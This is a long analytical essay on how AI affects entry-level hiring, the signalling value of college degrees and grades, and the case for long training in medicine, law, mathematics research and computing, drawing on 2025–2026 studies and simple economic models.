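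Davis measured pay growth for whole occupations, which does not show directly that experienced workers got raises. If a firm has five juniors on $1,000 a week and five seniors on $2,000, the average is $1,500. If two juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, the average rises to $1,625, although nobody got a raise. The same effect may explain some of the 16.7 percent rise in average pay in computer systems design since late 2022, against 7.5 percent nationally, because employment in that industry fell by 5 percent. Still, Davis's results fit the higher early return to experience that Levy Yeyati and colleagues found by comparing individual workers.

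### Denmark and Norway

American graduates entered the job market during a slump in technology hiring, so evidence from other countries is useful. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), an update of their Danish study of chatbots, reports that most employers in exposed occupations have introduced them, that workers say the tools make them more productive, and that new tasks, such as checking AI's output, are common. Earnings and recorded hours have still not changed. The estimates rule out an effect larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release, and they are no different for people in early-career jobs.

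Humlum and Vestergaard find that workers who adopted chatbots have been moving into better-paid occupations where the tools are more useful, but too few have moved to raise average earnings. Comparing workers would miss graduates whom nobody hired, but comparing workplaces should detect a drop in hiring, because employing fewer beginners would reduce recorded hours.

Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps*, tracked all private-sector employment in Norway up to February 2026. Since October 2022, employment had grown by 0.1 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and 0.3 percent in the least exposed, which is practically no difference.

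If AI alone were eliminating entry-level jobs, Denmark and Norway should show at least some of the American decline, since workers there can use the same models. Danish and Norwegian firms may be slower to reorganise, or their labour markets may protect beginners better. But the contrast makes it more plausible that something specific to the United States caused part of the decline there.

### Interest rates, the technology slump and too many graduates

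The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates steeply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and a firm that wants to save money usually stops hiring before it dismisses anyone. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment up to mid-2025, but finds no evidence that they explain the rapid fall in hiring at the most exposed firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap they found was still widening in June 2026, long after rates had peaked.

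The end of the technology hiring boom is another explanation, and it is harder to dismiss. Firms recruited heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and Hill notes that this correction began before ChatGPT. The correction would hurt computing graduates most, and they are also among the most exposed to AI. It would also explain why earnings in the exposed majors were already weakening, and why hiring fell within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms were using it.

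Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap when they leave out technology firms and computing occupations. By November 2022, the exposed occupations had already lost the gains they had made since before the pandemic, so the later decline took them below their pre-pandemic level. The Texas comparison within industries also helps, because a general slump in technology would affect all occupations in an industry. These checks make it unlikely that the slump fully explains the payroll data. They do less to rule out the slump as an explanation for the Census study, whose most exposed majors depend heavily on software jobs.

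A surplus of graduates may also have made the weak job market worse for computing graduates, but it does not seem to have caused it. Students took years to react to the change. Gioino dates the first visible falls in computing enrolment to the 2025–26 academic year, so the classes of 2023 to 2026 had mostly chosen their majors when prospects looked good. But a surplus normally leads employers to hire more people at lower pay. The payroll data show employers hiring fewer young people at about the same base pay, which looks more like a fall in demand.

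Hiring has also slowed in general. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) points to weak seasonal hiring of teenagers in 2025 in sectors that AI barely affects. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of young people's worsening prospects between April 2023 and December 2025 to an overall decline in job openings. It attributes a smaller but meaningful share to demand for AI-related jobs, especially for graduates entering the job market for the first time.

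AI probably accounts for part of the decline in entry-level jobs, and for more of it in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023. Young people's employment grew in occupations less exposed to AI and fell mainly where people use AI to automate tasks. This is better evidence than the age pattern alone, because any hiring freeze hurts young workers first. Nobody has yet reliably estimated AI's share of the decline.

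### Graduates in jobs that need no degree

Much of the public alarm about graduates' jobs comes from a 2024 study by the Strada Education Foundation and the Burning Glass Institute. It found that 52 percent of new graduates were underemployed, working in jobs that do not require a degree, and that 45 percent still were ten years later. In *The Misplaced Panic Over "Underemployed" College Graduates*, Wildavsky (2026) replies that the study leaves out the 38 percent of graduates who went on to further degrees, including all the doctors and lawyers.

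Leaving out graduates with further degrees makes a large difference. If all of them had jobs that required at least a bachelor's, 45 percent of the remaining 62 percent, or about 28 percent of all graduates, would be underemployed after ten years. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, since some people with master's degrees are underemployed too. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which counts all graduates, put underemployment in June 2026 at 42 percent for recent graduates and 34 percent for graduates in general.

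These rates are high but not new. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that the share of recent graduates in jobs that need no degree has risen only slightly in three years. The share is still lower than it was for people who graduated after the 2008 financial crisis, and lower than it was as late as 2017. The institute concludes that AI exposure does not appear to be driving the weak market for graduates. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, found little change in the share of graduates entering the three most common occupations for their degree, even in computer science. That is hard to reconcile with the Census finding of a shift into retail and restaurants, unless much of the shift was between employers rather than kinds of work.

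Wildavsky is right that the 52 percent figure exaggerates the problem, and it can't be evidence of AI's effects because it covers people who graduated before AI could have affected them. But his reply supports long education more than it supports a bachelor's degree alone. The study's sample is the relevant one for a student who plans to stop after four years, and nearly half of it had no graduate job a decade later. Wildavsky also concedes that graduates' advantage over other young workers has narrowed. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026, against 7.2 percent for people aged 22 to 27 without degrees, a gap close to the smallest on record.

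## Whether employers can still trust the signal

Graduates still find work more easily than other young people, partly because employers believe that weaker students would struggle to get a degree. AI can undermine that belief even if it doesn't change what anyone produces at work. If students can use AI to do their essays and problem sets, they may earn the same diploma with far less effort, and employers who know this will learn less about a graduate from the diploma.

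### When coursework gets cheaper

In Spence's example, able workers produce 1 more than weaker ones, and a unit of schooling costs able students 0.5 and weaker students 1. Dividing the productivity gap by each cost gives the limits, so any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups. If AI cuts the weaker students' cost to 0.6 and leaves the able students' cost unchanged, the range shrinks to between 1.67 and 2. If it cuts the weaker students' cost to 0.5, schooling costs both groups the same and no requirement separates them.

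If a four-year degree counts as 1.5 units, as before, 1.67 to 2 units is about 4.4 to 5.3 years. Employers would therefore have to ask for a longer degree to keep telling applicants apart, whereas a smaller gap in output calls for a shorter one. The table shows what happens if they keep asking for four years, assuming that the two groups are equally large and that employers pay graduates what they produce on average.

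| Weaker students' cost per unit | Length of degree that separates the groups | Weaker students who take a four-year degree | Graduates' extra pay | Able student's gain after the cost of study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.7 to 5.3 years | none | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 3.3 to 5.3 years | none | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 4.4 to 5.3 years | 1 in 9 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | none | 1 in 3 | 0.75 | 0 |

The four-year degree keeps its value when its cost falls from 1 to 0.8. Below about 0.67, weaker students start to enrol, and more follow until graduates' extra pay has fallen to what the degree costs a weaker student (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 in the third row). The degree loses value gradually, and by 0.5 able students gain nothing from it either.

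AI probably saves able students some effort too. If it cut the effort per unit of study by the same percentage for both groups, able students would need a longer course to stand out, but their total effort would stay the same. Their total effort rises when weaker students save a larger percentage. For example, if weaker students' effort per unit falls to 0.6 while able students' stays at 0.5, the least total effort an able student needs to stand out rises from 0.5 to 0.83. Vaccari shows that AI can leave people worse off overall even if employers still judge everyone correctly, because the extra work of standing out can outweigh the effort AI saves.

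### What happened to job proposals

The best evidence that AI can break a signal comes from job proposals rather than degrees. In *Making Talk Cheap*, the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert study coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where workers bid for small contracts with a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, on contracts worth $30 to $250. Tailoring was a useful signal to employers because workers who tailored their proposals had spent more time on them and were more likely to complete the job.

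After language models spread, employers gave much less weight to how well a proposal was tailored, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job. Among proposals that workers wrote with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to take less time to write.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market without any signal from proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often, partly because able workers charge more and so lose out when employers judge mainly by price. The total gain to workers and employers fell by only about 1 percent, and able workers bore most of the harm.

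Employers on the site gave more weight to workers' records instead. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analyses 5 million cover letters from the months before and after the AI tool's launch in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent. It fell even for letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell them apart from the others. The correlation between replies and a worker's record on the site rose by 22 percent, which favours established workers over newcomers.

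A degree is much harder to fake than a proposal, which took about a minute and a half on average to write even before AI. The results matter for graduates mainly because of what employers turned to next. Most people leaving college have little or no work record, so an employer who stops believing cover letters may rely more on a graduate's diploma.

### Grades since ChatGPT

Grades offer more direct evidence on degrees. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) followed 319 courses at a large Texas university from 2018 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks than in a course with none. Such tasks made up about a quarter of the average course, so the typical effect was closer to 3 points. The rise was concentrated in courses where homework counted for more than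 30 percent of the grade. This suggests that students hadn't simply learned more, since that should have raised grades in exam-based courses too.

Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, in *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, found that grades rose at an Israeli university, especially for lower-performing students, and concluded that employers can now learn less from grades. But Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, report that the rise was only about one point out of 100 and loses statistical significance in the strictest comparisons.

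Zumel Dumlao and colleagues ran a similar test at a large public university in the American Midwest and found no robust effect. Their data rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 on the four-point grade scale, less than half the step from B− to B. Students' admission-test scores predicted their grades about as well as before, even in courses with a lot of unsupervised work. One reason may be that instructors have been moving marks back to supervised exams since the pandemic. However, the data exclude most business, computing and nursing courses and end in autumn 2025.

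Neither American study found that fewer students were failing. Spence's model depends on who gets the degree rather than on their grades. So far AI seems to have blurred the difference between good and very good students more than it has helped weak students graduate.

Evidence from individual courses is more worrying. *Argus* (2026) scored homework for signs of AI use and compared the scores with exam results. The two were almost unrelated in 2022 and 2023. By spring 2026, students with more suspicious homework tended to do worse on both midterms (a correlation of about −0.52) and, less strongly, on the final (−0.31). Weaker students may rely on AI more, or relying on AI may have kept students from learning. Either way, good homework has become a poor guide to what a student can do alone.

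*Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) examined mathematics classes at Wenzhou-Kean University in China. Average homework marks were above 90 in every class, while averages on the supervised finals ranged from 49 to 79. In the third calculus course, homework marks correlated only weakly with final exam marks (0.27 and 0.39 in the two classes), while marks on the midterm, which was also supervised, correlated much more strongly (0.69 and 0.54). Requiring handwritten homework did not help, presumably because students can copy out a machine's working. The study has no data from before AI, so some of the gap between homework and exam marks may predate it.

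A course at Brown University made national news in 2026 when the average mark fell from 95.7 on a take-home midterm to 48.8 on a supervised final. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, found a correlation of 0.06 between students' two marks. They would expect 0.4 to 0.7 if both exams had measured the same ability, even after allowing for nerves and a harder final. Cheating with AI would explain the low correlation, but so would a final that tested very different material, and we cannot tell from the marks which explanation is right.

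### What supervised exams can restore

Students seem to change how they work only when they are unsupervised. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares the time students spent on mathematics problems that AI could easily solve with time spent on graph problems that it could not. After ChatGPT's release, time spent on the solvable problems fell by a further 11.6 percent in unsupervised assessments but did not change in supervised ones.

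Supervision restores the difference in cost between weaker and stronger students that Spence's model needs. Suppose AI makes coursework equally easy for both, at a cost of 0.5 a unit, but supervised exams still cost weaker students 1. If exams make up a third of the work, weaker students' average cost is 0.67, and a four-year degree is just about enough to keep them out. If exams make up half, the average is 0.75 and the degree keeps them out by a wider margin. So a university doesn't have to supervise everything. Many universities are already changing their assessments. Topaz and Bahl report that scheduled take-home finals at Princeton fell from 168 to 49 between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

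Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open practice site for competitive programming where nobody prevents people from using AI, and looked for habits that suggest AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Some users also appeared on the rosters of two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Stronger signs of AI use had no clear link to improvement in this group, but among the other users they went with slower improvement, by about 6 percent of the average gain for each standard deviation in those signs. In one of the contests, people who had shifted further towards AI-style practice tended to be on higher-scoring teams.

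One explanation is that some people use AI to avoid practice and others to practise better, and only the second group qualifies for the contests. The two groups' practice records look alike, so an employer would need the supervised contest result to tell them apart. The evidence is only suggestive, because Yao inferred AI use from behaviour, the contest result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the elite programmers studied may differ from other people in many ways.

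Exams also cannot show everything that coursework used to show. A student who let AI do four years of assignments and then crammed for exams would have shown less of the diligence that Caplan thinks employers pay for. Long projects are hard to supervise.

More checking may not always help employers, because AI companies can respond to it. In Vaccari's model, applicants can offer both written work and evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. When employers can demand more of such evidence, an AI company may make more money by helping weaker applicants imitate able ones instead of selling to the able ones. Employers can then know less about applicants than before. This result depends on a single company dominating the market.

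### Research papers and research assistants

Researchers face the same problem after the degree, because committees judge them largely by written work. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) models applicants who can either study their field deeply or use AI to write papers they only partly understand. Recruiters see each applicant's list of papers and interview result. Applicants who understand the field always pass the interview, while others sometimes pass by luck.

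Suppose a job is worth 100 to an applicant and the interview catches 60 percent of those who lack understanding. A talented applicant who relies on AI still gets the job 40 percent of the time, so deep study adds 60 in expected value and makes sense only if the extra effort outweighs less than 60 of the job's value. A better interview raises this limit. But if recruiters value papers enough to hire for them alone, the interview makes no difference and nobody studies deeply. Another possible outcome in the model is that recruiters expect shallow study from everyone and hire nobody, which leaves applicants no reason to study deeply. Pal and Park note that a working group in theoretical computer science has proposed reading at most three works per applicant and holding "chalk talks", in which applicants explain their research at a blackboard.

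*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models an earlier stage, the years that many aspiring economists now spend as poorly paid research assistants in the hope of a strong recommendation for a PhD. AI lets assistants produce polished routine work without much thought, which Wang calls "effort laundering", so professors learn less about who is talented. It also lets more assistants build an impressive record while the number of PhD places stays the same. If AI raises the number of strong applicants for 100 places from 200 to 400, each applicant's chance falls from one in two to one in four. Wang expects recommendations to depend more on original contributions that professors can watch develop, and suggests short oral exams. Both models are theoretical, and neither estimates how large these problems are.

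### Hiring without the degree

Employers could test applicants' skills themselves instead of relying on degrees. The National Association of Colleges and Employers reports in *Employer Use of Skills-Based Hiring Practices Grows* that 70 percent of the employers it surveyed for 2026 use "skills-based hiring", up from 65 percent a year earlier. They use it mostly in interviews (87 percent) and initial screening (65 percent).

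The share of employers that screen applicants by college grades fell from 73 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in the 2026 survey. AI is unlikely to have caused most of the fall, because the share had already dropped to 37 percent in 2023, according to *Nearly Two-Thirds of Employers Use Skills-based Hiring* (Gatta, 2024).

Skills-based hiring has done little to displace the degree. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Skills-Based Hiring Remains Top Practice for U.S. Employers in 2026* reports that 79 percent of entry-level jobs still require a bachelor's degree. Currie (2025), in *Do Tech Workers Still Need College Degrees?*, cites research by Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute which found that for every 100 jobs that dropped the degree requirement, firms hired fewer than four additional people without degrees. Most employers seem to test skills in addition to hiring graduates.

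A hiring experiment suggests that a cheaper credential can make up for some missing education. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, showed 1,725 recruiters pairs of invented CVs for office assistants, graphic designers and software engineers. CVs that listed AI skills were 8 to 15 percentage points more likely to get an interview, which partly or fully offset having less education. For office assistants without a college education, a university certificate in AI raised the chance by up to 25 percentage points.

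In most cases, though, a certificate helped applicants little more than just claiming the skill. Claiming a skill takes no effort, so it will probably stop impressing recruiters once every applicant does it, as happened with tailored cover letters. The recruiters also faced no consequences for choosing badly, and they were only choosing whom to interview.

### Will the degree lose or gain?

Employers could lose trust in degrees along with other written evidence, or they could rely on degrees more because everything else has become easier to fake. The second outcome looks more likely for degrees that include a lot of supervised work. Up to 2025, AI had only a small effect on grades and no clear effect on who passed. Cover letters lost much of their value within months, and most new graduates lack the usual alternative, a work record. Degrees earned mainly through unsupervised coursework are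 much less protected against faking.

The university's name may gain the most value as a signal, because selective universities choose their students before AI can help with any coursework. Fortune (2026) reports a survey by the recruitment research firm Veris Insights in which 26 percent of more than 150 companies recruited only from a shortlist of universities, up from 17 percent in 2022. The survey does not show that AI caused the change. If employers mainly trust the admissions decision, they have less reason to wait four years for students to graduate.

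A student can still gain financially from a degree that loses part of its value as a signal. In the earlier investment example, a degree was worth 5.6 years of high-school pay if the signal made up 30 percent of the premium and lasted for a whole career. If the signal lost a quarter of its value from the start, the degree would be worth 4.7 years. If it lost half, the degree would be worth 3.8 years, equal to the pay the student gave up to get it, leaving nothing to cover tuition.

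## Choosing long training: medicine, law, research and computing

In medicine and law, a degree has value beyond the skills it teaches and the ability it signals, because the law generally forbids people to practise without one. A hospital cannot hire a self-taught surgeon, even if it is sure of the person's ability. Research and computing have no such rule, so anyone may publish a theorem or sell a program. The table compares the four careers for an American student leaving high school.

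| Career | Years of training | Main cost | Is the degree a legal condition? | What AI now does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 11 to 15, the last 3 to 7 as a paid hospital resident | About $229,000 for the medical degree, and forgone pay | Yes | Prescribes some acne treatments under a doctor's review |
| Law | 7 | Three years of high tuition and low earnings | Yes, in most states | Drafts contracts, patents and other documents |
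| Research | 9 or 10, often followed by temporary research posts | Forgone pay | No | Proves open theorems, designs and runs experiments |
| Computing | 4, or about 6 with a master's | College tuition and forgone pay | No | Writes, tests and runs code |

*College grads in 'AI-proof' careers like psychology and education* (Angelo, 2026) gives the figure for medicine. Doctoral students usually pay much less because universities give them more aid than other graduate students get, often through assistantships that cover some or all of their tuition (Brookings, *Graduate degrees pay, but it's complicated*).

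### What graduate degrees have paid so far

In *Returns to Specific Graduate Degrees*, the economists Joseph Altonji and Zhengren Zhu used Texas administrative records to estimate how much each of 121 graduate degrees adds to pay. They compared what people earned with what the same people would probably have earned without the degree. The average gain was 16 log points, or 17 percent, but it varied widely by field.

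A medical degree raised earnings by 110 percent, a law degree by 59 percent and a master's in business by 16 percent, according to TaxProf Blog's *New Data on Whether Graduate Degrees Pay Off* (2026). Angelo puts the change in lifetime income, after the cost of study, at 173 percent for medicine, 41 percent for law and 13 percent for business. Medicine does better on this measure, probably because doctors' pay climbs steeply for years after they qualify. The figure is 6 percent for computer science, 2 percent for computer engineering and minus 8 percent for psychology. The gains in engineering are small partly because the students were already well paid. Those in electrical and computer engineering earned over $82,000 a year before they started.

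These people trained and worked before AI could do graduate-level work, so the figures show how much extra pay each degree's holders could lose to it. A law degree could still pay off despite considerable risk. Suppose it adds 59 percent to pay over a forty-year career, and a year's tuition costs half of what the student would otherwise earn. By the formulas in the earlier investment example, the degree breaks even if the chance of AI wiping out the gain is about 7 percent a year. A master's in computer science breaks even only if that chance is close to zero.

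The averages also hide large differences between students. TaxProf Blog reports that the gain from a law degree is roughly half as large for Black and Asian students as for white students, and that it rises steadily with the rank of the school. The Practice's *Value to a Degree* (2026) cites Georgetown University research that describes the average gain from law school as limited. That is hard to reconcile with the 59 percent figure, but both groups of researchers find that graduates of the top schools gain most.

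### What a licence protects

American states license doctors and lawyers. A doctor must earn a medical degree, pass a series of national exams and complete at least a year of residency, which is supervised work in a hospital. In most states, a lawyer must earn a three-year law degree and pass the state's bar exam. A few states, including California and Virginia, accept several years of supervised study in a law office in place of the degree.

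A licence can stay valuable after people stop paying for the skill behind it. If AI could choose treatments as well as any doctor but only a doctor could sign the prescription, patients would still have to pay a doctor. In the investment example, an eight-year course needed a 264 percent premium to break even when the risk of losing that premium was 10 percent a year. If a licence cut that risk to 3 percent, a 78 percent premium would be enough.

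But a licence limits who may do the work, not how much each person can do. Suppose 100 lawyers each draft 10 contracts a week, and AI lets each of them draft 20. If lower prices lead clients to order 1,500 contracts a week instead of 1,000, 75 lawyers can draft them all, and a quarter of the jobs disappear even though every contract still has a licensed lawyer responsible for it.

A professional licence protects pay best where few new people can get one. The number of new doctors is tightly limited because each needs a residency place. The federal government pays for most of these places, and since 1997 Congress has restricted how many it supports. Nothing similar limits the number of law students, so new lawyers can face a shortage of jobs even though only licensed lawyers may practise.

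### The forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made a forecast about radiology like the one Tarifi made about medicine in 2025. He said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that within five years AI would read X-rays and other scans better than radiologists could, though he allowed that it might take ten.

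A student who ignored Hinton and entered medical school in autumn 2016 would have finished the degree in 2020 and a typical radiology residency in 2025. That year, Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress that American radiology programmes were offering a record 1,208 residency places. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

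AI did learn to read many kinds of scan well, so the forecast's main mistake was to assume that this would lower radiologists' pay. Radiologists spend only part of their day reading images and the rest on work such as advising other doctors and supervising scans. Hospitals also order more scans when reading them gets faster, and the rules generally still require a doctor's signature.

The episode is good evidence that a forecast about a task can be roughly right and still be bad career advice for a decade, but it doesn't show that radiology is safe. Most of the products hospitals bought after 2016 looked for one condition in one type of image, and today's general models can do far more. A student who enters medical school in 2026 will finish a radiology residency in about 2035.

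### An AI that writes prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began testing whether an AI system could issue new prescriptions, a task the law reserves for licensed clinicians. The system, from the company Nolla Health, prescribes for acne at prices from $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines.

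The legal basis is a contract with the company, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). It releases Nolla from certain rules for twelve months from the launch. The state division that licenses doctors is also a party. The state does not endorse the product, and patients whom the AI physically harms can still sue under any law the state has not waived.

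The pilot is a warning to anyone who relies on a licence for protection, because Utah relaxed the rule with only an agreement between a company and two state offices. Acne creams are among the least risky things doctors prescribe, so the pilot is a weak test of how much doctors stand to lose. But it does show how the protection might weaken even if the law still requires a doctor, since one doctor could cover a very large number of patients. If each review took five minutes, the first 500 patients would occupy a doctor for about 42 hours in total, and the weekly samples would take much less time per patient.

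Legal protection also depends on politics. Doctors are well organised and will probably resist wider permissions for AI, while patients who cannot get an appointment and governments that pay for health care have reasons to want them. A medical student has to guess how that dispute will stand in the 2030s and after, as well as how good the models will be.

### Lawyers' first jobs

Brian Leiter, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, suggested in February 2026 that half of all law jobs could disappear within five years. Even if only a quarter do, he wrote, law schools will shrink much more than they did after the 2008 recession. TaxProf Blog's *Leiter: Will AI Soon Cause a Massive Contraction in Law Schools?* (2026) reprints his argument. His evidence was an essay by the head of an AI company and a remark by a former student, now an experienced litigator, who expects AI to eliminate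 many jobs for first-year lawyers. Neither gives much support to either figure.

Leiter makes a stronger case that even a moderate fall in legal work would seriously hurt law schools. If lawyers work for about 35 years, roughly 3 in every 100 retire each year, or 15 over five years. If firms needed 10 percent fewer lawyers after five years and dismissed no one, they would hire 5 new lawyers instead of 15, a cut of two thirds. To shrink by 25 percent, they would have to hire nobody for five years and dismiss 10 of every 100 lawyers.

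The market for new lawyers was not especially strong before AI. The Practice reports that the class of 2024 had 1,800 fewer job openings than the class of 2007. New lawyers also have no equivalent of the hospital residency, in which public money pays for beginners to learn.

Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* proposes training junior lawyers and consultants the way hospitals train residents. Hospitals employ residents as practising doctors whose main job is to learn. Residents treat patients from the start, and senior doctors discuss the residents' decisions with them and gradually give them more freedom. Instead of spending years on document review, junior lawyers would watch negotiations, practise courtroom arguments and gradually take over cases. Consultants would join client presentations from their first day.

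The proposal would address a problem, since evidence from wages and hiring suggests that AI replaces what beginners already know but not what they would go on to learn. The difficulty is who would pay for the training. American taxpayers support medical residencies through Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people, but the proposal would not ask them to support training at law firms. Instead, companies that automate entry-level jobs would pay into a training fund, much as large British employers pay a levy that they can reclaim only by spending it on approved courses.

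Without such a fund, a firm that trains a junior lawyer for three years can lose that lawyer to a rival that spent nothing on training. A fund would share the cost, but officials would have to decide which firms had automated a job and which had merely stopped hiring. Residencies also work in medicine partly because nobody can practise without one. If the legal profession made them compulsory, students would take longer and pay more to qualify. The scheme also assumes that the judgment residents acquire will still be valuable when they finish.

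### Doctoral study in mathematics

Research requires no licence, so the law does not reserve the work for people who have trained to do it. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) estimate that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician. A young researcher may spend months on such a result.

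In October 2026 three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 universities. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70 percent said the chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, while 9 percent said it had risen. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, 76 percent of those who answered expected AI to make it harder to get a post that can lead to tenure, and 81 percent had considered changing their plans, though only 8 percent had decided to do so.

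The respondents were volunteers, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. The question also makes no distinction between a fall from 50 percent to 45 and a fall from 50 to 5. On the other hand, they answered before an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November, which had been open since 1859.

In DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) ("Young mathematicians lose heart: a survey from MIT's mathematics department"), one respondent compares the cost of a postdoctoral researcher, about $40,000 a year, with the cost of a professor's use of AI, which might be $2,000. If the two produced the same papers, few departments would choose the researcher. But universities also need people to teach, and DeepTech expects this to protect young mathematicians for a few years.

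Etingof and Gerovitch accept that AI will produce a great many theorems but deny that this makes mathematicians obsolete, because they think people will still have to understand, connect and explain the results. They want universities to hire on the strength of talks, discussion and oral examination as well as papers. Many young mathematicians don't find this reassuring. More than half of the respondents would leave if the only work left were to digest and explain AI proofs. DeepTech reports that some of them see this future as a comfortable story for tenured professors and ask who would fund it. They also expect AI to learn to explain proofs. That last objection seems to me the hardest to answer, because the models already explain mathematics well.

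Most people with doctorates never hold an academic post for long, so a bleaker outlook for those posts matters less to the value of a doctorate than it might seem. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that, across science in general, roughly 53 percent of people leave academia at the end of the PhD and roughly 3.5 percent spend their whole career there. For most students, the return on a doctorate depends on jobs outside academia, which the survey did not cover.

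Factors other than AI are also discouraging young researchers. New full-time enrolment in American graduate programmes in science, engineering and health fell by about 10 percent between 2024 and 2025 (Quinn 2026, *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*). The drop came before most of the AI results that alarmed the mathematicians. *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (Powell 2026) links young scientists' growing doubts about the PhD to changes in federal funding and in policy on international students.

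### Computing and the flight from uncertain careers

Students have reacted most strongly in computing. The Practice reports that the number of American students majoring in computer science quadrupled between 2005 and 2023, then grew by only 0.2 percent in 2024. In autumn 2026, computing enrolment fell by 12.4 percent at four-year colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent in graduate programmes, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center. Enrolment in health subjects grew at all three levels.

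A one-year fall of 12.4 percent is larger than it sounds because it covers students in every year of study. If the four classes had been the same size and nobody had switched subject, the new class would have been about half the size of the one that left.

Palazzo (2026), in *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, models what happens to pay when people avoid careers whose future is hard to predict. Young people in the model choose between 14 paths, among them law, medicine, computer science, manual trades and no training at all. Expected pay on each path, in logs, is:

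E[w] = ln α + ln A + μ − (1 − α) ln L

A is the productivity of people with that training and L is their share of the workforce. The term μ is the expected effect of AI on demand for them. Palazzo sets α at 0.65, so pay rises by about 0.35 percent if 1 percent fewer people train. People dislike risk, so they compare the paths by a lower figure:

Ω = E[w] − (ρ/2) σ²

Here σ² is the uncertainty (variance) of AI's effect and ρ measures how much people dislike risk. They subtract a risk premium, the pay they would give up for certainty.

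If uncertainty about one small profession adds 10 log points to its risk premium, then with Palazzo's settings employment there falls by about 6 percent, and the scarcity of workers raises expected pay by about 2 percent. The extra pay compensates for the risk, so a student who dislikes risk as much as others do gains little by choosing a career they avoid, but someone who minds it less could do well.

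When Palazzo fits the model to American data, architecture is the most uncertain path. It loses 4 percent of its workers even though expected demand for architects rises, and 7 percent if people are more averse to risk. Expected pay changes by no more than 6 percent on any path, because people move from careers that get worse into those that improve.

That narrow range could reassure students, but it depends mainly on the forecasts that go into the model. Palazzo measures AI's expected effect as the change in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year job forecasts between the 2021 and 2024 editions. For single occupations these revisions range from about −20 to +20 percent, and they are smaller for whole paths. The formula for how much of a change in demand reaches pay, for a path with a small share of the workforce, is:

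Share reaching pay = 1 / (1 + β(1 − α))

If β, the weight people give to the future, is 0.8, then 78 percent of a shock to expected demand passes through to pay, and movement between careers absorbs only about a fifth. Pay falls by about 6 percent if expected demand falls by 8 log points, 18 percent if it falls by 25, and 32 percent if it falls by 50. The 6 percent figure is too low for a student who expects AI to do much more than official forecasters expected in 2024.

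The model may also understate how much the official forecasts affect pay. The forecasts are for the number of jobs, but Palazzo enters them as changes in demand. In the model, only about five eighths of a change in demand becomes a change in jobs, because when demand falls, pay falls too, which drives some people away and keeps employers hiring the rest. A forecast of 10 percent fewer jobs therefore implies that demand falls by about 16 percent. Correcting for this would widen the range of pay changes to roughly 10 percent either way.

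Movement between careers also takes time, because only new students can choose a different one. People who have already qualified therefore bear nearly the whole shock until a smaller generation replaces them. The employment results depend on an assumed average risk premium of 10 percent.

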